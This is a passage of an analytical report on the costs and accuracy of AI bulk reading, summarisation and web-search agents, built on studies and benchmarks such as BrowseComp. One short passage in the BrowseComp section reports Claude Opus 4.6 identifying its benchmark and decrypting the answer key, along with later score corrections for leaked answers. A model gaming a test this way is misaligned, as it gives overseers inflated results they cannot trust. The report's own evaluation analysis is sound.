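The cost of bulk reading is probably falling more slowly than 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye find that the cost of a given score is falling 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competition drives the price down. Sorting posts by topic is an old ability, so the slower rate is the better guide. At that rate, the $50 million pass would cost about $11 million after a year, compared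 with under $4 million at the 13-fold rate.

List prices can change abruptly, and some rise. eWeek's *OpenAI Responds to AI Cost Pressure With Deep GPT-5.6 Price Cuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% on July 30, to $0.20 per million input tokens, which implies an earlier price of $1.00. GPT-6 Luna launched at $0.10 on September 22. The cost of a pass over the indexed web with OpenAI's Luna models therefore fell from $500 million to $50 million in eight weeks. The price of Google's cheapest tier rose from $0.25 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to $0.30 for the 3.5 version, and the price of Gemini 3.7 Flash will double on January 1, 2027, when a discount ends. Newer models may still do more for the money, but a customer who only needs simple sorting gains little from the added capability.

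Better chips explain only a small part of the overall fall in cost. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips grows by about 49% a year, which by itself would cut costs by about a third a year. Most of the rest presumably comes from more efficient software, small models that match older large ones, and competition.

Investors may be paying for some of the fall in prices. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, asked how the curve would look if it took account of AI companies' losses, since a company that sells below cost makes the technology look cheaper than it is. If investors are covering some of the cost, prices could rise again. A rise would matter less to someone who runs an open-weight model, because a downloaded model keeps working whatever its developer later charges.

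Another reader pointed out that the price leaves out retries, checks and the person who signs off on the result. In bulk reading, these can easily cost more than the model. If the $20 forum job flags 1,000 threads and a person paid $15 an hour spends two minutes checking each, the checking costs $500, regardless of the price of tokens.

### What else limits bulk reading

For most people who want to read the whole web with a model, downloading the pages is harder than paying for the model. At the pace of Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl, about 1,400 pages a second, fetching 250 billion pages would take five and a half years, while Google's API would need 11 days to process the text. Storing the text is much easier, since it would fit on about 90 hard drives of 20 terabytes each.

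More machines speed up a crawl of many sites but do little for a crawl of one, because each site can serve pages only so fast and may block a visitor that requests too many. A forum's 100,000 threads take about 28 hours to fetch at one page a second, and nearly 12 days at one page every ten seconds. Starting from an existing archive is a sensible way to avoid most of this wait, though the archive will have gaps.

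A developer's search tool also avoids the crawl, but its fees can exceed the cost of reading the pages it finds. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 searches, plus the model's normal rate for the text returned. Google charges $14 per 1,000 after a free monthly allowance. One OpenAI search costs a cent, as much as reading 100,000 tokens with Luna. If a search leads the model to five pages of 2,000 tokens, finding them costs ten times as much as reading them. A project like Asirvatham and colleagues' study of school curricula, with 50 searches for each of 3,000 counties, would cost $1,500 in search fees. That is affordable for a study, but covering the web this way would be very expensive.

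Developers also limit how much each customer can send. Google offers higher limits to paying customers and reserved capacity to large ones. Reading the indexed web in 30 days would take 11.6 billion tokens a minute, more than a third of the traffic Google's API handled in October 2026, and no ordinary account would get that. Reading it over a year would take about 3% of that traffic, which a very large customer might be able to negotiate.

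These limits come from a shortage of hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the group's findings, includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The lower figure is probably more relevant to bulk reading, which involves little writing and so relies more on raw computing than agents do. Demand for chips still exceeds supply, and a state that can't buy the best ones has less computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest. But 512 chips were enough for Essential AI's labelling, so the shortage limits filtering much less than it limits reading everything with a strong model.

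A copy of the web also goes out of date. If 1% of the indexed web's pages changed each day, rereading them with Luna would cost about $500,000 a day. The crawler would have to fetch at least 2.5 billion pages a day to keep up, about as many as Common Crawl fetches in a month. In practice it would have to fetch more, because the only sure way to tell whether a page has changed is to fetch it again. A company that already recrawls the web for its search engine has a large head start.

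Someone who watches a single forum avoids nearly all of this. Fetching its 1,000 busiest threads every hour takes one request every 3.6 seconds, and having Luna reread them all each time costs 20 cents an hour.

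## How accurately models read and summarise documents

A model can read a forum for $20, but the result is useful only if the model reports the contents of the threads accurately. Accuracy is easiest to test by giving the model a fixed set of documents and asking questions about them, because the tester knows the right answers and the model doesn't have to search.

### A test with known answers

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on questions about synthetic documents. Roig filled a database with invented entities and facts, then used templates to turn the records into readable text. No model could have been trained on these documents, and software could check every answer against the database.

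Some questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others require the model to count, add up or compare facts from several documents. The rest are traps, which ask about something that appears nowhere in the documents or about a detail that a particular document leaves out. If the documents were leases, a trap might ask for the rent on a building that none of them mentions. The right answer to a trap is that the documents don't contain the information. Roig's fabrication rate is the percentage of traps that a model gets wrong.

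Roig ran each model eight times at each of four settings of temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses the next token. The models processed 172 billion tokens in total, nearly all of them input.

When given 32,000 tokens of documents (about 16 news articles), the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated answers to 1.19% of the trap questions. Most other strong models did so for 5% to 7%, and the median model for about 25%. These rates are for each model's best temperature setting, which an ordinary user wouldn't know.

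Larger models did not reliably fabricate less. Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters, fabricated answers to 26.5% of the traps, while Qwen3 Next, with 80 billion, did so for 7.0%. Models that were similarly good at finding facts also differed in how often they invented them. Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air each answered about nine in ten single-document questions correctly, but Llama 3.1 70B fabricated answers to 49.5% of the traps and GLM 4.5 Air to only 3.4%, a difference that a test without traps would not have shown.

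### How accuracy falls as the input grows

The table gives Roig's fabrication rates for six of the models, using each model's best setting at each length. A dash means Roig did not test the model at that length.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
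| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50% | 56.67% | – |

At 200,000 tokens, or about 100 news articles, all 11 models Roig tested fabricated answers to more than 10% of the traps. The five models that did best at 32,000 tokens were not included because they weren't built for inputs that long. The comparison between Qwen3 Next and GLM 4.6 is more informative. They had the same fabrication rate on the short input, so that result gave no sign that one of them would fabricate far more answers on the long one.

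Longer inputs reduced accuracy most on questions that require combining documents. On short inputs, the best models answered these almost as well as single-document questions (GLM 4.5 scored 96.3% and 97.7% respectively), though the weaker Qwen3 14B scored only 43.7% on them, compared with 82.8% on single-document questions. On long inputs, strong models also did much worse on them. Qwen3 Coder 480B answered 93.1% correctly at 32,000 tokens but 60.7% at 200,000, where it still answered 81.7% of single-document questions correctly.

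Small reading errors add up when a question covers many documents. To count how many of 20 leases allow pets, a model has to read all 20 correctly. If it reads each one correctly 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 20 right only 54% of the time.

Long inputs can also make a model keep generating text until it hits the output limit. At 128,000 tokens and a temperature of zero, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its answers, compared with 2% at the highest temperature. People often set the temperature to zero hoping for accurate answers, and that setting did give the best overall accuracy in 60% of Roig's comparisons.

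These results favour giving a model one document at a time, as bulk processing does. A forum thread of 2,000 tokens is far shorter than the inputs that models handled poorly, and ordinary software can count the model's answers across documents.

### From fabrication rates to false answers

Roig's rates are shares of trap questions, which ask for something the documents don't contain, so a rate of 6% doesn't mean that 6% of all a model's answers are fabricated. That share depends on how often people ask such questions. A lawyer asking about the clauses of a contract rarely asks them, but someone asking the same question about thousands of strangers asks them most of the time.

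Suppose an adversary asks a model where each of 10,000 forum members works, and only 500 of them have mentioned it. A model that finds 97% of the real answers returns 485 correct employers. If it also fabricates an answer for 6% of the other 9,500 members, it adds 570 invented employers, and more than half the list is false. At GLM 4.5's fabrication rate of 1.19%, it would invent about 113, and about four-fifths of the list would be correct. A low fabrication rate matters more here than finding more of the real answers.

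Roig's figures may not apply to real forums, because the documents were made from templates. They contain no sarcasm, quoted replies or members who contradict themselves, which probably makes them easier to read than text on the web. But documents made from the same template look alike, which may make them easier to mix up. All the documents were in English.

The study also covers no closed models, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini, and it dates from around Christmas 2025, so newer models may well do better. But Roig's longest input was a fifth of the million-token window that Anthropic now offers, and the collapse of GLM 4.6 is a good reason not to assume that a model can use its whole window. OpenAI's cap of 128,000 tokens for web search therefore looks sensible, although at that length the five best open-weight models still fabricated answers to between 3% and 10% of the traps.

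A downloaded model can fabricate more answers on some servers than on others. At the same temperature, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers to 6.35% of the traps on one set of servers and 14.38% on another. Roig suspects that the servers ran different versions of the software that serves the model. For other models, the choice of hardware made almost no difference.

### Scoring a summary

A good summary can take many forms, so it can't be marked against a single right answer as a question about rent can. The usual way to score a summary's faithfulness is to split it into separate claims and check each against the source. "The council closed two libraries in March to save £400,000" makes claims about who acted, what they did, when, and how much they expected to save. If the source says the council only proposed the closures in March, the summary is unfaithful even though most of its details are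 right.

Faithfulness, like precision, measures how much of what a summary says is correct, but not what it leaves out. A summary of a medical trial that reports the benefit and omits the side effects can score 100%. Detecting omissions requires a separate measure, closer to recall, and someone has to decide which points the summary should have included.

People are slow at making these checks, so developers often give a second model the source and a claim and ask it to judge whether the source supports the claim. Roig avoided using models as judges, citing research that lists 12 biases in them. Roig also cites a test of RAGAS, a set of automatic measures for answers based on documents, in which its scores had a correlation of only 0.55 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

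Automatic judges do better when they are given the right answer. In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of simple questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro marked answers against a reference. A model from another company reviewed the answers marked wrong and judged only 3% of them possibly right. The review didn't cover answers marked correct, so it can't show whether the judge was too lenient.

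The judges agreed less about qualities that are harder to define. One judge found that Anthropic's models had expressed doubt in 39% of their failed answers, while another found doubt in 26%. Judging a summary is often more like judging doubt, because there is no reference answer and the judge has to decide whether a paraphrase went too far.

The more accurate the summaries are, the more a judge's own mistakes matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a judge makes the wrong call on 3% of claims. It will flag nearly all of the 10 wrong claims and about 30 of the right ones, so three-quarters of its warnings will be false alarms. The judge can still pick out about 40 claims for a person to check, but its count of errors will be about four times too high.

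### Where summaries go wrong

Where a fact appears in the source affects whether a model uses it. *Lost in the Middle*, a 2024 paper by Liu and colleagues that Roig cites, found that models struggle with information in the middle of a long input. A summary may therefore cover a report's opening and conclusion but miss a qualification on page 60. A faithfulness score wouldn't register this because it doesn't measure omissions. The models in that paper are several generations old, so the effect may be weaker today.

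Models can also make errors at the end of an answer. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model made a mistake in a simple text procedure, nearly all from the smallest models. In 42 of these, the model worked out the right result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

When models summarise scientific papers, they often make the findings sound broader than they were. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, even when told to be accurate. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

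Such a change can be as small as a verb tense. If a trial found that a drug "reduced pain in 40 adults with arthritis" and the summary says that it "reduces pain", every word is supported by the source, but the claim now covers everybody. A judge that looks for invented names and numbers would probably miss the change. The models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested are now old, but the newer models in their study tended to do worse than the earlier ones, so progress since then may not have removed the problem.

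Models sometimes replace a text's actual content with what is typical of similar texts. In 8% of the wrong answers Kelly and colleagues examined, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise when the question had changed a key detail. The same error would most distort summaries of unusual documents, which are often the ones people most want to find.

### Answers about the news

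An assistant answering a question about the news has to find sources as well as read them. The largest study of such answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. It involved 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages. In May and June 2025 they put a shared set of 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and some added questions of their own. In all, 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers, 2,709 of them to the shared questions.

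The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers to the common questions. A significant issue was one that could materially affect the reader, for example by misleading them. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, such as when the cited page didn't support the claim. Accuracy problems affected 20%, and 14% lacked context that a reader would need.

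Gemini accounts for much of the 45%. It had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mainly because of its sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%. The four had accuracy problems at nearly the same rate, 18% to 22%, so the 20% is a better guide to how well the assistants of the time reported facts.

Many of the errors were outdated information. ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot each named Francis as Pope a month after his death, and Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date he died. The answers also misused quotes. Of the 1,053 with direct quotes, 12% had significant problems with those quotes. Asked about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, Perplexity attributed statements to the union and the city council that weren't in the articles it cited.

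The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each question began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few readers would do, and the broadcasters lifted their blocks on AI crawlers, which gave the assistants better access than usual. The journalists were rating how assistants treated their own employers' work, and some may have been stricter than others. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found significant issues in 53% of the answers to its questions and problems with accuracy in 29%.

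The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier. In its results, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be due to chance, since the first round had only 362 answers and the second 237. The questions also changed between rounds, and the first round used paid versions of some assistants.

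Chatbots still made errors in more recent tests. In November 2026, NPR reported on a study of seven chatbots' answers about how to vote in the US midterm elections. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the answers were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for instance about a deadline. Claude's answers were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

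The British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and published the first results in October 2026 as *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive political questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied throughout. Some also changed their answers from one day to the next, which a test that asks each question once would miss.

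Fresh rumours are harder for models to assess. In an earlier trial, Full Fact (2026) asked ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models about false claims just before publishing its own articles on them. It recorded 39 major errors in five months, many involving fake or mislabelled pictures and videos. Several models treated an AI-generated photograph of a broken aircraft window as real. Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the error rate is unknown. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and OpenAI objected that the test used links to social media posts instead of the images themselves.

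Full Fact repeated its questions a few days later, after its articles had appeared. Every model that had been wrong about the aircraft window now got it right, and models that corrected themselves often cited the charity's article. They did better because they could now find a page with the answer, not because the models themselves had improved. On other claims, some models still gave the wrong answer even though the correction was online.

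### Why news answers have higher error rates

The 20% error rate for news is far higher than the few percent that good models get wrong in a test like Roig's, partly because Roig scored answers to narrow questions while the journalists scored whole answers. If an answer makes 15 claims and each has a 1.5% chance of being seriously wrong, about 20% of answers will contain a serious error. The assistants could therefore have been right about more than 98% of individual facts and still have had the accuracy rate that the EBU and BBC reported.

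The 45% is even less comparable, because it includes weak sourcing and missing context. Some of the questions also have no answer that software could check against a database. Of the answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", 40% had significant issues, not counting sourcing, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

Models struggle more to find the right evidence than to judge a claim once they have it. Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* measured how well models label claims as true or false, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall and gives every label equal weight. Relying on what they had learned in training, the models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped some models more than others. With evidence that the researchers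 had selected, the best score was 0.90, against 0.27 without it.

A search can also return a page that was correct when it was written but is now out of date. When the BBC asked Copilot whether to worry about bird flu, it said that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford and cited an article from 2006. Strictly speaking, the summary was faithful to its source. Models can't make this mistake in Roig's test because its documents never go out of date.

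Assistants could avoid some of these errors by admitting that they don't know. In the EBU and BBC study, they refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, down from 3% in the BBC's first round. Several broadcasters complained that the answers sounded confident whether or not they were right.

For most uses of automated reading, accuracy depends heavily on who supplies the text. A researcher with a collection of current documents can expect roughly the accuracy of the better document results, while a person who asks an assistant an open question about last week also gets errors from the search.

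### Getting it right every time

Most tests report how often a model is right on a single try. Someone processing a large collection also needs to know whether the model would be right every time on similar documents. Kelly and colleagues tested this with 544 simple questions, grouped into sets of one question and three close variants. The tasks included counting objects in a picture, reversing a string of letters and following a formatting rule.

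Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four variants four times. This measure is harsh because if a model gets a question right five times out of six, the chance that four answers drawn from those six are all right is only a third.

The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.2 and for the four models whose costs of reading the indexed web appear above.

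| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The models cheap enough to read everything with are the least consistent. More than half of the questions include an image, and misreading images caused 73% of all wrong answers, which partly explains Luna's low score. But on questions of reasoning and language, Luna passed only 52.2% of the groups, compared with Astra's 88.9%.

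Luna also ran with high reasoning, which people running bulk jobs would usually avoid to save money. Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 44.7% of the groups with full reasoning and 8.0% with none. A small amount of reasoning recovered 78% of the difference, so it is probably worth paying for on any task harder than sorting by topic.

These scores overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one model in their trial panel had got it wrong. People working without a calculator or a search engine answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, fewer than the best models did on a single try. That figure overstates human accuracy, because the researchers had dropped any question that more than one of its four human testers missed.

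On average, about half of the shortfall in consistency came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Asking a question repeatedly and taking the most common answer can fix only the second kind of error.

Asking a different model is of limited help, because models tend to fail on the same questions. In one group of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors. Models also don't reliably warn the reader when they may be wrong. By the first judge's labels, OpenAI's models expressed doubt in 7% of the cases they got wrong, and Google's in 14%.

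### A 1% error rate in a million summaries

People often quote an error rate for summaries without saying whether it is the share of summaries that contain an error or the share of claims that are wrong. If 1% of summaries contain an error, a million summaries include 10,000 faulty ones. If 1% of claims are wrong and each summary makes ten, about 96,000 of the million summaries contain at least one error.

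Models may refuse to summarise some documents. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the harmless requests in Kelly and colleagues' test. At that rate, a million documents would leave 16,000 without a summary, though refusals are easy to spot.

Checking all million summaries by hand, at two minutes each and $15 an hour, would cost $500,000. Checking a random 1,000 costs only $500 and gives a fair estimate of the error rate. If the checker finds ten errors, the true rate is probably between 0.5% and 1.8%. But the sample doesn't show which of the other 999,000 are wrong.

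A second reading by the same model would expose the errors it makes only some of the time. If errors in summaries divide as they did in Kelly and colleagues' test, about 5,000 of the 10,000 errors would recur unchanged.

If a model mislabels 10,000 threads in a million, a researcher can still use the labels to estimate what share of threads mention a certain medicine, because the errors change the estimate by at most one percentage point. The same errors make the labels too unreliable for an adversary who wants the names of the people taking the medicine. If those people wrote only 2,000 of the threads, the adversary's list would have about five false names for every true one.

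## How well agents search the web and compile reports

Most of the reading tests above supplied the documents, but on the open web an agent has to find them first. Agents have become very good at tracking down a single obscure fact. They are much less reliable at compiling a long report with a source for each claim.

### BrowseComp

The best-known test of how well agents search the web is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025. The answers are short, hard to find and easy to check. One example on Steel.dev, a website that collects benchmark results, asks which teams played in a certain football match between 1990 and 1994. The referee was Brazilian, each team received two yellow cards, only one of the four cards came in the first half, and one of the four substitutions followed an injury in the first 25 minutes. The answer is Ireland and Romania, who met at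 the 1990 World Cup. A match report can confirm this, but searching for the clues turns up little because hardly any page describes the match in those terms.

In OpenAI's paper introducing the benchmark, Wei and colleagues explain that people wrote each question by starting from a fact and adding clues that fitted it, until the fact was hard to find from the clues. Writers also checked that OpenAI's models of the time failed the question and that five simple Google searches didn't bring up the answer. A weakness of this method is that writers can't be sure nothing else on the web fits all the clues.

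Wei and colleagues then had people from the same group try 1,255 of the questions, though not their own, without AI. They could give up on a question after two hours, and did so on 70.8% of them. The answers they gave matched the reference 86.4% of the time, so they got about a quarter of all the questions right. Professional investigators would probably do better. Some of the mismatches may also be due to faults in the questions, in which case no honest searcher could score 100%.

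### Scores since 2025

The developers themselves reported the table's 2026 scores for single agents. OpenAI published its scores in *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of that model, and Anthropic published its scores in system cards, the long reports it releases with each new model. Anthropic's team scores also come from its system cards. Steel.dev collected the remaining figures.

| Date | System | One agent | Team |
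|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | GPT-4o with browsing | 1.9% | – |
| April 2025 | OpenAI Deep Research | 51.5% | – |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | – |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | 86.6% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% (4 agents) |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | 93.6% (10 agents) |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | – |

The scores from April 2025 show that a search tool achieves little by itself. GPT-4o with web search answered 2% of the questions correctly, while OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model without web access, answered 9.9%. Deep Research, which OpenAI built to search at length, answered half of them correctly.

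Models that anyone can download are close behind. According to Steel.dev, the open-weight Kimi K3 scored 91.2% in July 2026, though with 2.8 trillion parameters it needs a lot of hardware. AREX-2, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has only 27 billion parameters and scored 84.0% in September, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 in February. A model of that size can run on one well-equipped machine, so an adversary who wants to avoid the developers could run a capable search agent.

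### Teams of agents

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares single agents with teams on the same questions. In one type of team, ten copies of the model work on a question at the same time, each with its own tools and a million-token limit. They can message one another, and one of them leads the work and submits the answer. In another, a lead agent creates helpers as needed, and each helper sees only the lead's instructions, not the original question.

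The ten-agent team reached 93.6%, 3.1 points above the best single agent in that comparison, and failed about a third less often. It was also an estimated 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a budget of 10 million tokens. A team of five was 5.6 times faster, so adding five more agents saved hardly any time. The arrangement with helpers scored 2.8 points above the same single agent.

These gains cost money, since more agents use more tokens. They also depend on whether agents can do parts of the work at the same time. One agent can look for Brazilian referees while another goes through lists of matches. Extra agents would help less with a question in which each clue leads to the next.

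Anthropic calculated the times from token counts at fixed speeds, so users might see different times. It also ran the comparison on a pre-release version of the model and warns that the results are only a guide to relative performance. The team's 93.6% therefore isn't strictly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 91.5%.

### How far to trust the scores

The questions have been public since 2025, and a model that searches the web can come across the answers. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) records that in one test Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

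Anthropic lowered two scores after a better check for leaks, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. The single-agent score fell from 83.97% to 83.73% because the model had reached three of its answers, out of 1,266 questions, by unintended routes. The team's score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The check had flagged 11 of the team's answers, but the team still got eight right when Anthropic reran those questions with the leaking pages blocked, so it also lost three.

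So leaks that are visible in search records seem to have raised the scores very little. Answers that a model learned in training are harder to rule out, because they don't show up as suspicious page visits. Claude Opus 5 has a knowledge cutoff of May 2026, more than a year after BrowseComp appeared. A developer can filter its training data for the benchmark, but outsiders can't check how well the filter worked.

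A larger problem in comparing models is that their budgets differ. Anthropic let Claude Opus 5 use up to 10 million tokens on a question, about 1,400 times as many as the search for Claude Shannon's birth date took. Whenever its context reached 200,000 tokens, the model condensed the material and continued. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of effort. The software around the model also affects scores. Steel.dev lists scores of 78.6% and 69.0% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, and the two setups differed only in how the system cleared old material out of the context window. That 9.6-point difference is larger than the one between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

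The order of the models at the top of the table means little. With 1,266 questions, a score of 91% has a margin of error of about 1.6 points either way from chance alone. Faulty questions may also account for some of the remaining failures.

BrowseComp also includes only questions that have an answer somewhere on the web. Unlike Roig's test of document reading, it has no trap questions, so an agent never gets credit for concluding that there is nothing to find. A score of 91% therefore doesn't measure how often the agent would invent an answer when asked for a fact that nobody has published.

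### What the search engine contributes

A BrowseComp score measures a model and a search engine together. If an agent fails, its queries may have been poor, or the search engine may have returned the wrong pages for good queries. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by replacing the live web with a fixed collection of documents, so that researchers can change the search engine and keep everything else the same.

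To build the collection, the researchers gave OpenAI's o3 the questions with their answers and had it find web pages supporting each clue. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were enough to answer each question, and looked for more where they weren't. The researchers kept 830 of the original 1,266 questions. To add misleading documents, they broke each question into about seven simpler searches and included the pages Google returned. The collection contains 100,195 documents, with an average of about six useful ones for each question.

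Each model was tested with two search engines. BM25, a long-established method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B converts the query and the documents into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, so it can match different wordings. For example, one BrowseComp question mentions a character who received help from "selfless ascetics". BM25 would probably miss a page that calls them monks, but Qwen3-Embedding-8B might find it.

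| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding | Searches per question (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10 |

The better search engine added 14 points to the scores of GPT-5 and o3 and more than doubled those of the two weaker models. But the choice of model mattered more. GPT-5 with the worse search engine easily beat GPT-4.1 with the better one. GPT-5 also made over twice as many searches, which probably explains part of its advantage.

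Chen and colleagues also had the models state their confidence in their answers. With BM25, GPT-4.1's stated confidence was off by an average of 69 percentage points. Since it got only 15% of the questions right, nearly all of that error must have been overconfidence. GPT-5 was off by about 14 points. An agent may stop searching once it has high confidence in a wrong answer, so overconfidence could explain some of the difference in the number of searches.

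The setup limited every model's performance somewhat. Each search returned five results, each cut off after 512 tokens, and for 13.5% of the questions the answer came after the cutoff in every document that contained it. The collection is also much smaller than the indexed web, which made the right page easier to find than it would be online, and using o3 to help choose the evidence may have excluded the hardest questions. Later versions use larger collections. *CORE* (2026) tests agents on 232 questions with about six million Wikipedia articles to search, and on the BrowseComp-Plus questions with a 400-billion-token web collection that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

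### Finding every item

BrowseComp scores agents on finding a single answer, but many real tasks require a complete list, such as every company that supplied a certain part or every study of a drug.

*Characterizing Deep Research* (2025) introduced LiveDRBench, a set of 100 questions about science and world events. One type asks for the research papers that use every one of several named datasets. The benchmark scores answers by F1, which combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. For example, a model that found three of four correct papers and included two wrong ones would score 0.67. The best system, OpenAI's Deep Research, averaged 0.55. If its precision and recall were equal, it would miss 45 of every 100 correct items and include 45 wrong ones.

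That was in August 2025, and today's agents would no doubt do better, but a better model doesn't remove the difficulty. An agent that finds each item nine times out of ten will, on average, miss two items on a list of 20. It also has trouble knowing when to stop, because it can check a single answer against the clues in the question but can't find anything on the web to confirm that a list is complete. DeepSearchQA tests the same ability with 900 questions that require exhaustive lists, and Anthropic now reports its models' F1 scores on it alongside their BrowseComp results.

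### How searches fail

In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined agents' full search records to find where searches went wrong, which a final score doesn't show. They ran two fairly weak agents, built on GPT-5-mini and MiroThinker-30B, on about 400 questions from four benchmarks, including 100 from BrowseComp. They then used GPT-5 to classify the errors in the records.

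To see how the main types differ, suppose an agent has to find out how many novels a minor author published, and the right answer is five.

- The agent ignores evidence it has already found. A search result mentions a fifth novel, but the agent carries on with the four it had listed before. MiroThinker did this kind of thing on 12 of the 100 BrowseComp questions and GPT-5-mini on two.
- The agent relies on snippets, the short extracts that a search engine shows under each link. One snippet says "author of four novels", and the agent never opens the page, which goes on to describe a fifth under a pen name. This happened on 17 questions with MiroThinker and 20 with GPT-5-mini.
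- The agent stops early. It finds one list of four novels and answers without looking for another. GPT-5-mini did so on 20 questions and MiroThinker on four.
- A website blocks the agent. A library catalogue has the full list but responds with a CAPTCHA, so the agent falls back on a bookshop that stocks only four of the novels. MiroThinker ran into blocks in 392 of its 4,666 steps on BrowseComp, or about four times per question.

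In each case the agent answers "four", and a user who sees only the answer can't tell which failure produced it.

Poor search queries were the most common problem on BrowseComp, accounting for 47 of MiroThinker's questions and 41 of GPT-5-mini's. In one case, the answer was a music video called "The Light". The agent searched for bands with "Saint" in their names, videos about grief between mothers and children, and national tragedies, but never settled on a candidate or opened a useful page.

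The two agents failed in different ways, which suggests different remedies. MiroThinker kept going but searched badly and overlooked what it found, while GPT-5-mini tended to stop early. On XBench-DS, a Chinese benchmark, GPT-5 classified GPT-5-mini as having stopped early on 75 of 100 questions. GPT-5-mini still got 41 of the 100 right, so it must often have guessed correctly from incomplete evidence.

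Agents can make errors in many steps and still reach the right answer. For instance, they sometimes typed a page's address into the search tool instead of opening the page, then tried again. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained an error, but 63% of its answers were right.

Yu and colleagues take the close match between error-free searches and correct answers as support for their categories, but the judge had access to the right answer while classifying the errors, which weakens this evidence. The error counts also come from agents that got about 15% of these BrowseComp questions right. The best agents fail far less often, and their failures may be of a different kind.

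### Reports with citations

*DeepResearch Bench*, the usual test of deep research systems, contains 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. It scores the quality of the writing and analysis separately from the citations.

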